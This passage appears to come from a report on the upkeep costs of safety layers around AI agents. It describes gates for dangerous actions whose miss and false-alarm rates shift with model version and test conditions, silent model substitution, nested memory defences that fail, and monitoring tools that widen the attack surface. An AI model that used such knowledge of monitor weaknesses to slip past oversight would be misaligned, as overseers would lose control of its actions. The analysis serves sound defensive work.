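Upkeep is harder to estimate. Someone has to write rules for new services, update exceptions and retest the stack when a model changes, which can happen without warning. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. Yang recommends logging this field for every call.

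A model update can also change the balance between misses and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones. When Yang reran the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The version wasn't the only cause, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had only 6 false alarms under different test conditions. A change in either the version or the conditions could leave an operator with a gate that performs very differently from when they measured it.

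Adding layers also adds software that can break. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports a test of four defences for an agent's memory. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one of them could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported tests. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

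Protective software can also give attackers a way in, as the vulnerability scanner in LiteLLM's build apparently did. Monitoring tools may need access to prompts, files and tool results, so compromising one could expose more than compromising the agent. Giving each tool only the access it needs would reduce this risk but add permissions to configure and check.

In the Cowork leak, a proxy written in-house by Anthropic failed. A second proxy closed the gap but added more new code to maintain and test.
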